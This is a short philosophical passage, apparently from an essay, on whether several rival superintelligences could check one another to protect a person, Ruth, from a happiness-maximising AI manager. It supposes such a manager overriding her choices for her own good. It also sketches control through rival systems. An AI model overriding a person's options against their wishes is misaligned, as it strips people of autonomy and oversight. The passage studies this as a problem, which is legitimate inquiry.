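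Several superintelligences might do better than one. Rost suggests that systems with different aims could check one another, and Bales suggests that people could ally with some against others. The aims would have to differ, because two fully informed managers that both aimed for the greatest happiness would agree about the conservatory, and neither would defend Ruth against the other. She would need a system that was strong enough to restrain a manager and that aimed to keep her options open even when she would be happier without them. She would then be like a peasant with two rival lords. Such a peasant is better off than one with a single lord, because she can appeal to either against the other, but she still needs one of them to take her side.
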